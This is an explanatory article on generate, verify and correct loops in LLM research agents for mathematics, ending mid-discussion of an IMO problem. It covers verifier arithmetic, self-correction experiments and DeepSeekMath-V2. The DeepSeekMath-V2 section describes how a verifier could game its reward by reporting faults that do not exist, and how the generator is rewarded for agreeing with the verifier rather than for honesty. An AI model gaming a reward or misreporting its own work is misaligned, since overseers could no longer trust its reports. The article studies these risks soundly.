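# Generate, verify and correct loops in LLM research agents: how iterative checking changes the reliability of mathematical outputs

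## What the loop is and why a single attempt is unreliable

In a generate, verify and correct loop, a language model (the generator) writes a candidate mathematical proof, a verifier checks it, and a further model call (the reviser) repairs the faults the verifier reports. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts. One language model can fill all three roles in separate calls. Since 2025, several groups have built research agents around such loops, and some of these agents have proved new mathematical results.

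The simpler alternative is to ask a strong model once, and by late 2026 this often works. In October 2026 First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, gave ten problems to five systems. First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, solved seven correctly for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines calls to GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty expert reviewers took two days to establish which solutions were correct. Someone with only GPT-6 Astra's ten answers would have had no easy way to tell which three were wrong.

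### Models, agents and harnesses

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a finite sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability distribution over the next token. The model writes by sampling a token from this distribution, adding it to the sequence and repeating, so two runs on the same question can give different proofs. Training makes true statements more likely, but sampling doesn't check them against the mathematical facts, so the model can write a false lemma in the same confident prose as a true one.

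A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. An agent consists of a base model and a harness, which is everything except the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the order of the calls. Liu also gives a more explanatory definition of a harness as a system for managing context, which should supply what the task needs at each step and keep out whatever is irrelevant or misleading.

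The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. If it requests a literature search, for example, the harness runs the search, appends the result to the context and lets the model continue. Other tools run code or submit a formal proof to a checking program. Memory consists of files or databases outside the context, where the harness keeps counterexamples, failed approaches and earlier verification reports. A long investigation produces more text than any context can hold, and without these notes an agent can waste computation on an approach that has already failed.

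How much a tool helps depends on the type of error. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that internet access alone did not stop their model from inventing references. Extensive training in tool use made references to nonexistent papers much rarer, and the remaining citation errors were subtler. Running Python code reduced calculation errors only marginally, probably because the model already calculated well.

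A harness also does not necessarily improve on its base model. MerLean, another entrant in October, used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as base models, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). It solved four of the ten problems, three fewer than plain queries to GPT-6 Astra. Ten problems are too few to rank systems finely, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a harness helps.

### How a fluent proof goes wrong

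A critical error is a false step that breaks the proof. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, give a clear case from the project's June round. The problem concerned a weighted sum of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, with weights adding up to 1. For which p does the sum reach its mean with probability at least p? One harness submitted a proof that rested on a comparison lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the lemma. The proof credited this lemma and a second key estimate to published papers, and neither result seems to appear in them. In the same round another system set out to prove that a certain structure in computability theory does not exist, when it does. (Its developers reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of the run.)

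A justification gap is a step that may be true but that the proof does not adequately argue. The referees in June repeatedly found proofs that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail, then appealed to "standard arguments" at the difficult point. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit in the coding agents the team tried before building their own proof system. Careful detail in most of a proof is therefore poor evidence that its hardest steps are sound.

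Sometimes the unargued step is false. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, discuss a question from First Proof's first round about a probability measure from quantum field theory. The question was whether the measure and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events, and the answer is no. The model's proof relied on the claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, a claim it presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The later steps followed correctly from this claim, but the answer was wrong because the equivalence fails in three dimensions, and that failure was the subject of the question.

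Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs that they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model that is now old. All eight were wrong. Each depended on at least one unsupported claim, but the researchers could not confirm any invented citations. Their detector, which searched for phrases such as "well-known" and passed the matches to a second model to judge, caught four of the eight proofs. The other four applied real theorems or valid manipulations in settings where they do not hold, without a telltale phrase that the detector could search for. Eight proofs are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors, but they do show a class of error that a citation check cannot catch.

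Models make two kinds of citation error, and Feng and colleagues give an example of each. Asked about a particular knot, a model without search derived its answer from "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent paper, for which it gave a journal, volume and page numbers. A model with search credited a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain the result. The second kind of error takes more work to catch because someone has to open the paper and read it.

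Finally, a proof can be correct in every line and still prove something other than what was asked. One problem in First Proof's first round asked for a random process with a prescribed long-run distribution and excluded trivial constructions that use the distribution itself to define the process. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee note that the model's answer was a textbook construction of the kind the problem excluded. An and colleagues also saw proofs that changed a quantifier, added an assumption, or proved a special case instead of the full theorem.

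### Why research differs from contests

Much of the early evidence about loops comes from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where solutions are easier to write and check than in research. Every contest problem has a solution, the syllabus is fixed, and the graders know an answer in advance. Feng and colleagues point out that Olympiad solutions usually run to a few pages and use standard school-level theorems, while research papers often span dozens of pages and draw on a vast literature.

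A researcher has no guarantee that a solution exists or that known methods can reach it. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms. Liu adds that published papers contain errors and leave out failed attempts, so a model's training data contain little about how mathematicians find proofs. Longer proofs also leave more chances for error. If each step of a proof were right with probability 99%, independently of the others, a proof of 100 steps would be entirely right only 37% of the time.

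*First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project in February, presents it as a response to benchmarks made of contest questions. Its problems still fall between contest questions and open research, because the organizers choose only problems for which a human has already found a short proof (at most 8 pages in June and 12 in October). As in real research, nobody can grade the answers against an answer key. A valid proof may take a route that the human author never considered, so two or three specialists have to read each submission.

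Success rates are much lower on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each, with a budget of $300 per problem, at 68 open conjectures from the collection of Paul Erdős's problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models none. These results are not directly comparable with the seven out of ten, because Bloom had picked the problems for interest and difficulty and the models had to deliver machine-checkable proofs. Further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. A single failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model, since GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all four attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three.

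### One cycle, step by step

Many loops begin with a plan that splits the theorem into intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which. In QED, a system by An and colleagues, each claim must be a precise mathematical statement, and the plan marks the hardest and most novel one. The generator then writes a complete proof. A well-designed harness requires the generator to state every cited theorem in full, so that the verifier can compare the citation with its source.

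The verifier receives the problem and the finished proof and reports what is wrong and where. In most designs it works in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the proof. Feng and colleagues found that this separation helps a model recognize flaws it overlooked while writing. They offer two possible reasons: training may reward guessing, and a long chain of reasoning may make its conclusion seem better supported than it is. But a fresh context does not make the verifier independent. An and colleagues first used one model to write and verify proofs in separate calls, and the verifier still often missed subtle flaws.

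If the verifier reports no significant errors, the system accepts the proof and stops. Otherwise, it must either repair the proof or start again. An agent can waste a lot of effort by abandoning a sound plan at the first obstacle or by repeatedly patching a hopeless one. QED gives this decision to a separate agent, which has three options. If the plan is sound but was carried out badly, the prover rewrites the proof under the same plan. If the plan has a structural gap, the planner revises it. If the whole approach is flawed, the planner starts again with access to the record of earlier failures. Each option has a limit, so the process ends. A revision can make a proof better or worse, so the verifier checks each new version.

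An and colleagues compared this process with single queries on two open problems in probability. GPT-5.5 Pro made five independent attempts at each problem, and all ten left out essential steps. QED solved both, and experts accepted its proofs, which were 20 and 15 pages long. The comparison favors QED because the team chose these two problems from among QED's successes. Spending was also unequal, since one of the two QED runs cost about $1,000, enough for more than eighty single queries at the roughly $12 per problem that GPT-5.5 Pro cost in First Proof's June round.

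The verifier can be a language model or a program such as Lean, and acceptance means something different in each case. A language model reads ordinary mathematical prose and can object to a vague step or a misquoted paper, but it can also accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Lean is a formal language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. It needs a formalization, which is a translation of the statement and proof into its own language. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, explain that acceptance by such a program establishes that the exact formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Acceptance does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem or that an accompanying prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave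 GPT-6 Astra a wrong argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was wrong.

### What acceptance is worth

How far to trust an accepted proof depends on the verifier and also on what reaches it. Let a be the share of candidate proofs that are valid, s the probability that a valid proof passes, and f the probability that an invalid one passes. The valid share of accepted proofs is then

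as / (as + (1 − a)f).

Papers usually report the complements of s and f. The catch rate, or true negative rate (TNR), is 1 − f, the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects. The false-rejection rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is 1 − s, the share of valid proofs that it rejects.

In a hypothetical set of hard problems, one candidate proof in ten is valid (a = 0.1), and the verifier accepts 90% of valid proofs (s = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (f = 0.2). Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 valid proofs and 180 invalid ones pass. Only 33% of the accepted proofs are valid, although the verifier rejects four out of five invalid proofs. On easier problems with a = 0.5, the same verifier would give 82%. A loop can therefore be less reliable on research problems than on contest problems, even if its verifier is equally accurate on both.

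The obvious remedy is to check each proof more than once and accept it only if it passes every time. If the verifier's mistakes are independent from one check to the next, requiring five passes raises the share of accepted proofs that are valid above 99%, but only 59% of valid proofs pass all five checks.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that 5% of invalid proofs contain a flaw that the verifier misses on every pass, and that f for a single pass is still 0.2. Five passes then give a valid share of only about 57%.

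| Passes required | Valid proofs that survive | Valid share of accepted proofs, independent mistakes | Valid share of accepted proofs, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99% | 57% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99% | 44% |

In the last column, extra checking eventually makes the results worse, because each further pass discards some valid proofs but none of the proofs with the invisible flaw.

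Different models can share blind spots of this kind. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test in which 11 models searched 200 papers for 717 known issues. Together they found 645 and missed 72, or about 10%. The issues included overstatements in the prose as well as mathematical faults, so this figure does not estimate the share of invalid proofs that a verifier would miss. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports a smaller case, involving a system that entered the 2026 olympiad. The system's final panel of checks passed its proofs for all six problems, but the official graders gave full marks to only four and one point out of seven to each of the other two. A separate jury of models had also credited those two proofs.

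Some verifiers do far better than the one in the illustration. An and colleagues report that QED's verifier, running on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidates and that experts upheld all 17. The valid share is 100%, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs it accepted were wrong in the long run, all 17 would still be valid about one time in twenty.

Retrying also gives the verifier more chances to accept an invalid proof. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, so every candidate is invalid, and a strict verifier wrongly passes just 2% of them. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The loop returns the first proof the verifier accepts, and an expert must then find the fault. These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent. The risk is smaller if they all repeat one error that the verifier catches. It may be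 larger if the reviser works from the verifier's reports, because each round removes the faults that the verifier can find and may leave the others in place.

### Problems solved, abstention and conditional accuracy

A single score can hide how a loop changes a system's results, so three quantities matter in every case. The first is the share solved, which is the number of correct proofs divided by the number of problems attempted. A count of solved problems means little without the number attempted, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI results: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The second is the abstention rate, which is how often the system returns no solution instead of an unreliable one. The third is conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers among the problems the system chose to answer. The share solved equals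 the share answered multiplied by the conditional accuracy.

October's results show why all three measures are necessary. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and solved three, according to the summary in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It therefore solved 30% of the problems, abstained on 50% and had a conditional accuracy of 60%. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, so its share solved and its conditional accuracy were both 70%. Siege abstained on half the problems and was still no more reliable on the rest. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the harness, because the base models differ and Siege gave only five answers.

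Suppose a system gives seven right answers and three wrong ones, and an added verifier withholds two of the wrong answers and one of the right. The number of problems solved drops from seven to six, three problems go unanswered, and conditional accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. The system has proved nothing new, but a mathematician with little time for checking might well prefer the version with the verifier. First Proof's scoring in October took that preference into account by counting a declined problem as zero on a correctness scale from −1 to 1.

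## Can a model correct its own work without outside help?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without any new information, such as an answer key or feedback from a calculator, proof checker or second model. A loop in which one language model generates, verifies and revises works this way unless the harness adds tools. Researchers have tested the idea since 2023, mostly on questions with a short final answer, because a program can grade those. In most of these tests, the systems always give an answer, so the share solved equals the conditional accuracy, and both are called accuracy below.

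### The experiments of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it to follow that feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat until a stopping condition is met, and the model needs no further training. In one task the model had to write a text containing all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%.

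In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attributed this gain to a difference between the prompts. The original prompt had not clearly told the model to include every concept, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When the first prompt contained the full instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 82% of the concepts at its first attempt and 75% after revision.

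The main experiments tested reasoning. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, all four models were less accurate at the end than at the start.

| Model | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
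| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions, but the other models answered only a random sample of 200. GPT-4-Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers, which could be chance, while GPT-4 ended with 13 fewer and Llama-2 with 51 fewer. The models also did worse after revision on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5's accuracy on that set fell from 76% to 38% after one round.

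Part of the problem was GPT-3.5's prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. In one case, the model had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at $5 for four, spends $75 in 30 days. After this prompt, it reported a mistake in the calculation and ended with a wrong answer. More neutral wording reduced the damage but did not remove it. When the models were asked only to verify their answers and explain, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy slipped from 91.5% to 91.0%, but Llama-2's still fell from 62% to 41.5% in two rounds. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

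### Why an answer key inflates the results

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction on the same kinds of question, but they checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once it was correct. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Accuracy cannot fall under this method because the model never revises a correct answer.

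Even random guessing would improve accuracy if an answer key showed which answers to retry. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so making up to two random guesses at each question GPT-3.5 first got wrong, without repeating an option, would correct half of its wrong answers. Accuracy would reach 88%, close to the 90% the model reached with its own retries. A gain of this size is therefore poor evidence that the model can correct its reasoning, and a user who already has the key doesn't need the model to answer the questions.

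A signal to stop correcting is legitimate if the system would also have it on a new problem. Unit tests can provide such a signal for a computer program, and Lean can provide one for a formal proof, without anyone knowing the solution beforehand.

Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers, with a simple majority vote among independent answers. With nine answers generated per GSM8K question, debate reached 83.0% and the majority vote reached 88.2%. A single answer scored 76.7%. Majority voting doesn't work the same way for proofs, because two valid proofs may have little in common. The nearest equivalent is to generate several independent proofs, using the same total compute as the proof loop, and let the same verifier choose among them.

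### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the error or because it can't repair an error it has found. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these abilities separately. Several leading models of the time generally struggled to find mistakes in step-by-step reasoning, even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was and had them correct their work, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

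This result suggests that verifying is harder than revising. The comparison makes revising look slightly easier than it is, though, because giving the reviser the location of a mistake also confirms that there is one. In a real loop, the reviser may receive a report of an error in a correct proof.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were also given a correct reference solution.

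### Repairs and breakages

A simple model shows when revision helps. Suppose that each round repairs an invalid answer with probability c and breaks a valid one with probability b. If accuracy before the round is A, accuracy after it is

A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, that is, when (1 − A)c = Ab. This happens at

A = c / (c + b).

Suppose each round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability c and makes a right answer wrong with probability b. A round then raises accuracy when it is below c/(b + c) and lowers it when it is above. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − b − c. With c = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the level is 75%. A system that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 54%, 62% and 67% in three rounds, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78% and then 77%. The same reviser can therefore help a weak generator and harm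 a strong one. If 95% of first answers are right, revision helps only when c is more than 19 times b.

A system that checks its work against an answer key never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy then approaches 100% over repeated rounds, even if the chance of correcting a wrong answer in each round is small. With a 10% chance per round, a system that starts at 40% accuracy would reach 93% after 20 rounds.

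Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this model and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the observed ones. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of initial answers whose accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, so when all the initial answers were right, revision made many of them wrong.

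The GPT-3.5 results on GSM8K also fit. The run with the answer key implies that the model corrects about 19% of its wrong answers per round. Given that rate, the first revision without the key implies that the model also changes about 7% of its correct answers to wrong ones. These rates predict 74.5% accuracy after the second revision, and the observed accuracy was 74.7%.

Several other papers use the same two-rate model. *MarkovScale* (2026) reports that the two rates are stable enough to predict accuracy, and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) applies the model to the most common answer among several samples. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses it to argue that a long loop can make progress even if its individual checks are unreliable. However, the loop can raise accuracy only to the balancing level, which is 25% when c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, no matter how long it runs.

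The model assumes constant rates, which is a weakness when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a reviser repairs half of the wrong answers with probability 0.6 and can never repair the other half. The average repair rate is 0.3 in the first round but only about 0.17 in the second, because many of the repairable errors have already been fixed. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, but they tested short questions, instructions and small programs, not proofs.

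In a loop with a verifier, both rates depend on the verifier. The repair rate c is the catch rate multiplied by the probability that the reviser fixes a rejected invalid proof. The breakage rate b is the false-rejection rate multiplied by the probability that the reviser breaks a rejected valid proof. Even a perfect reviser cannot raise c above the catch rate, so improving the verifier may help more than improving the reviser.

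### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to judge its own proofs

The experiments so far used models without further training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find faults in its own proofs. They had noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tends to rate it correct, even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws. Other groups addressed this problem in the harness, the code that runs the model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* uses separate verifier prompts, and Feng and colleagues' agent Aletheia runs verification in a fresh context.

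The DeepSeek team began with a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, generated candidate proofs and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verifier had to list the issues it found and give a score s′. If the expert's score was s, its reward was

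1 − |s′ − s|.

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier could earn full marks by rejecting a flawed proof for faults that don't exist, and its report would then misdirect the reviser. The team had experts rate the verifier's reports and used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. After the team made the meta-verifier's rating a further factor in the verifier's reward and continued training, the average quality rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so they are not an independent measure. OSVerify, a later system, also separates finding errors from confirming them.

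Finally, the team trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The trained verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is high only if the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the written assessment accurate. For a proof that the verifier scores 0, a generator that also scores it 0 and describes its errors accurately receives 0.24, while one that gives it a perfect score receives nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The generator therefore does best to find and fix its errors before it answers, and to report any it can't fix.

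This scheme rewards agreement with the verifier, which is not quite the same as honesty, because the generator gains nothing by admitting a kind of error that the verifier misses. As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the scoring. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the issues it reported. A proof received a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none of these issues. In the last two rounds of training, automatic scores replaced human ones entirely, and quality checks showed that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment.

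The team measured the effect of repeated revision on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, a list of candidate problems for the olympiad. For each problem they ran 32 separate attempts. In each one the generator kept revising its proof until it gave itself a perfect score or reached the limit on rounds. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives these average scores, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Maximum number of rounds | Average over all attempts | Best attempt per problem, chosen by self-assessment |
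|---|---|---|
| 1 (no revision) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Revision nearly doubled the average score. The generator's self-assessments were also informative, since proofs chosen using them scored well above the average. But the scores came from the team's own final verifier, whose earlier versions had supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain could come from proofs that suit this verifier better without being more correct. Revision also gave the generator more tokens to work with, because it often could not finish a difficult proof within the 128,000 tokens of a single attempt.

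Human graders did confirm the results of a larger search. For each contest problem, a single model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then selected the 64 best proofs and revised them using the reported issues, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. The graders judged that this search solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs, so a user could have learned from its reports which solutions to distrust.

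The experts graded only the final proofs. Without a comparison run that used the same amount of compute to generate independent proofs, nobody can tell how much of the result came from revision and how much from the number of attempts. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model can learn to judge its own contest proofs usefully. It needed no outside help when it solved the problems, but it had learned from expert scores during training.

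### Which conclusions still hold

Revision no longer generally lowers accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with publicly available weights. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K and for 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied Self-Refine to four models from 2026 on 170 contest problems. All four improved by 4 to 12 percentage points.

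The rates of repair and breakage explain much of the variation. The last column of the table below gives the balancing level, c / (c + b). The contest row combines the four models and allows up to three rounds of revision, while the other rows show one round.

| Models and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Balancing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
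| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% |
| Four models of 2026, contest problems | 42.2% | 50.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 79% |

The DeepSeek and Phi models are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both broke far fewer right answers than Llama did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired wrong answers at about ten times the rate at which it broke right ones, but it had so few wrong answers to repair that revision did not improve its score. The score fell by only four questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. Zhang limited the model's reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts reached that limit.

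The conclusion that models judge their own work poorly has held up better, at least for models without special training. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), two small models checked their own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Qwen3-4B flagged only 12.5% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B only 8.8%. When the models flagged an answer, it was wrong at least 95% of the time. Their acceptances were much less reliable, as 46% of the answers that Qwen3-4B accepted were wrong, and 44% of those that Qwen3-8B accepted.

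These figures also imply that such a check would achieve little as a filter. If the system withheld every flagged answer, Qwen3-4B would abstain on about 6% of its attempts, and its conditional accuracy would rise from about 50% to 54%. For Qwen3-8B, the gain would be about two percentage points.

The test does not show how well a strong verifier can work. Xu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and presented each solution as the model's own earlier reply. Their prompt also told the verifier to reject a solution only if it found a specific error that changed the answer, and to accept when in doubt. A stricter prompt would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. Zhang describes an even more lenient verifier. OLMo-3-7B had to either keep or change each of its GSM8K answers, and the harness kept the answer if the model made no clear choice. All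 1,301 readable answers stayed the same, including 768 wrong ones.

Zhang trained classifiers to predict which answers would benefit from revision, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, and revising only the selected answers lost that entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

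Newer work also supports Tyen and colleagues' finding that models can repair an error once they know its location. Zou and colleagues built a harness that divides a solution into key claims and checks them in order. It stops at the first claim that fails and passes an explanation of the failure to the reviser, which reworks the solution from that point. Across the four models, this method repaired 152 of 393 wrong answers and broke only 5 of 287 right ones, which raised accuracy from 42% to 64%. It does not count as intrinsic self-correction, because the checks could use algebra software and run Python code. On one of the models, it used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine.

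Huang and colleagues' warnings about using answer keys and comparing methods with unequal computation apply to any model. Zou and colleagues compared a first answer, written with extended reasoning switched off, with the result of up to three rounds of feedback and revision, so part of Self-Refine's eight-point average gain may come from the extra computation. A model with extended reasoning switched on already does some checking and revising before its first answer, which leaves less for a loop to add. None of these tests measures how much a leading model of late 2026 gains from revising its own work with reasoning switched on.

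## Huang and Yang's loop for contest proofs

*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025), published days after the 2025 IMO, gives complete proofs for five of the six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, wrote them in a loop of verification and correction, without web search, code or extra training. The problems were too new to be in the model's training data. A later version, retitled *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reports the same score for xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

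### From first draft to acceptance

The generator's prompt puts rigor ahead of the final answer, so a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning counts as a failure. If the model can't find a complete solution, it must report this and present only what it can prove, such as a key lemma or one case of a larger argument. Its response opens by stating whether the solution is complete or partial, followed by a sketch that states the main lemmas in full. The detailed proof comes next, without commentary or failed attempts.

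Huang and Yang read a random selection of these first solutions and found most of them poor. One reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in a single call, and proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. The first call almost always reached this limit, often before the model had solved the problem.

The next step, self-improvement, returns the draft to the model with a prompt to review and improve it. The model gets another 32,768 tokens for this, and Huang and Yang saw a noticeable improvement. No verifier has read the proof yet, so the gain comes from the model's second look and the additional tokens for reasoning.

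The verifier then checks the solution and writes a bug report, which lists the issues and explains each one. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes any issue that isn't real. The reviser corrects the proof to address the remaining issues. If it disagrees with one, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage to prevent the same misreading. The corrected proof goes back to the verifier.

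Reviewing the report protects valid proofs from needless repairs. But the review can only remove objections, so its mistakes make the loop less strict. The verifier can raise a wrongly deleted objection again in the next round, when it rereads the whole solution.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. If critical errors or major gaps persist through the rounds, the system rejects the proof. Huang and Yang then start again from a new draft, and can also run several attempts in parallel.

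Five checks are much more useful if the verifier's mistakes are independent, as the arithmetic of repeated passes showed. In this loop, the same model reads the same text with the same prompt each time. Huang and Yang also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to a low 0.1 to avoid random errors. That probably makes the five readings more alike.

### What the verifier has to do

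The verifier is prompted to act as a strict olympiad grader and to find problems but not fix them. Without this restriction, it could fill a gap while reading and then judge its own repaired version of the proof. It must go through the solution step by step, justify its assessment of each step and classify every issue as a critical error or a justification gap.

If the verifier finds a critical error, it explains the error and skips all later steps that depend on it, but still checks the independent parts. For example, if a proof splits into cases and one case contains an error, the verifier still checks the others. For a justification gap, the verifier explains what is missing, assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. This lets the reviser learn about several faults in one round.

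The report opens with an overall verdict and a list of findings, each with a quotation of the faulty passage. The reviser can use the quotation to locate the error, and the error's location was the information that helped models most in Tyen and colleagues' experiments.

The prompt includes a short sample report with two findings. One is that a solution swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap, for instance by proving uniform convergence. This is classed as a justification gap because the swap may well be valid. The other is a critical error, in which the solution infers from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The inference fails when A = 2, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 0, because A − C is then −3 and B − D is 1. The sample verdict is that the solution is invalid because of the critical error.

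The boundary between the classes is less clear in practice. Huang and Yang observe that a minor gap can be just a concise argument, and that their verifier sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps. However, a major gap that nobody can repair invalidates the whole proof.

### The problem that all three models missed

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in every row and every column. The correct answer is 2,112. With each of the three models, the loop ended with the answer 4,048 and a flawed proof that no smaller number is possible.

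The figure of 4,048 comes from a simple construction. In each row, one tile covers everything to the left of the uncovered square and another covers everything to the right. Two of these tiles are unnecessary, because one uncovered square is in the first column and one is in the last, so the construction uses 2N − 2 tiles on an N × N grid. Gemini's attempted proof that this is the minimum depends on the claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows.

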